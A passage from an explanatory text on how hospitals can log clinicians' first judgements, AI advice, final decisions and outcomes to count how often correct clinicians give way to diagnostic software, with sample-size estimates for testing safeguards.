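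The reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the earlier answers. This takes longer than choosing between two opinions, and she may overlook a small abnormality that the software had marked. She can look at the marks and both answers afterwards, if the hospital keeps a record of her first judgment. Where a missed disease is the main danger, the hospital could instead let the AI add recalls but never cancel them.

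### Logging decisions so that reversals can be counted

Clinicians' own impressions are no substitute for records. After the knee scan experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. To count reversals, a hospital needs four linked records for each case:

| Record | What to include | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The answer, the clinician's confidence and the time, locked before the advice appears | Whether there was a right answer to lose |
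| Advice | The exact output, the software version, and whether the clinician saw it | Whether the machine was right, and what a suppression system hid |
| Final decision | The action taken, and whether a clinician, a protocol or a reviewer decided it | Whether the clinician changed her mind or was overruled |
| Later outcome | A biopsy, follow-up or independent review, with its date | Who was right |

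With all four, the hospital could recognise a harmful reversal that an incident report would probably miss, such as when the radiologist removed a clot from her report.

The outcome is the hardest part of the record to complete. Hospitals usually learn more about patients they treat or test further than about those they send home, so they discover some kinds of error more often than others. They can reduce this bias by asking specialists to review a random sample of all cases, including those where the clinician and the machine agreed. The review would also show how common false confirmations are.

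Keeping the records also takes time, and doctors may give a careless first answer if they regard it as a formality. Some may worry that a lawyer could use the log to show that they abandoned a correct diagnosis. A hospital that wants honest entries would have to tell its staff who can see them, and it would have to avoid using them to discipline individuals.

A hospital can first run the program silently, without showing clinicians its advice, and compare its answers with their normal decisions. This shows how often the program would contradict a correct clinician, but not how often the clinician would give way. Patients go without the program's corrections during this period, so prolonging it leaves more clinicians' mistakes uncorrected.

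Once the program is in use, a hospital can use the log to measure how often clinicians keep right answers and accept corrections, and whether either rate changes after a software update or differs between day and night shifts. In the earlier example, a clot program used on 10,000 scans a year disagreed with a correct radiologist 300 times, and she gave way 60 times. A year of complete records would put the true rate of giving way between about 15% and 25%. The figures for a single ward or a small group of patients would be much less certain.

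The hospital could also use the log to test a safeguard, for example by randomly choosing the weeks in which radiologists see the program's explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in how often correct radiologists give way, it would need about 200 cases with the safeguard and 200 without it in which the program contradicted a correct radiologist. Collecting these would take about 16 months. The hospital would also have to count how often the program corrected radiologists' mistakes over the same period, because radiologists who ignored the program would also have fewer harmful reversals.
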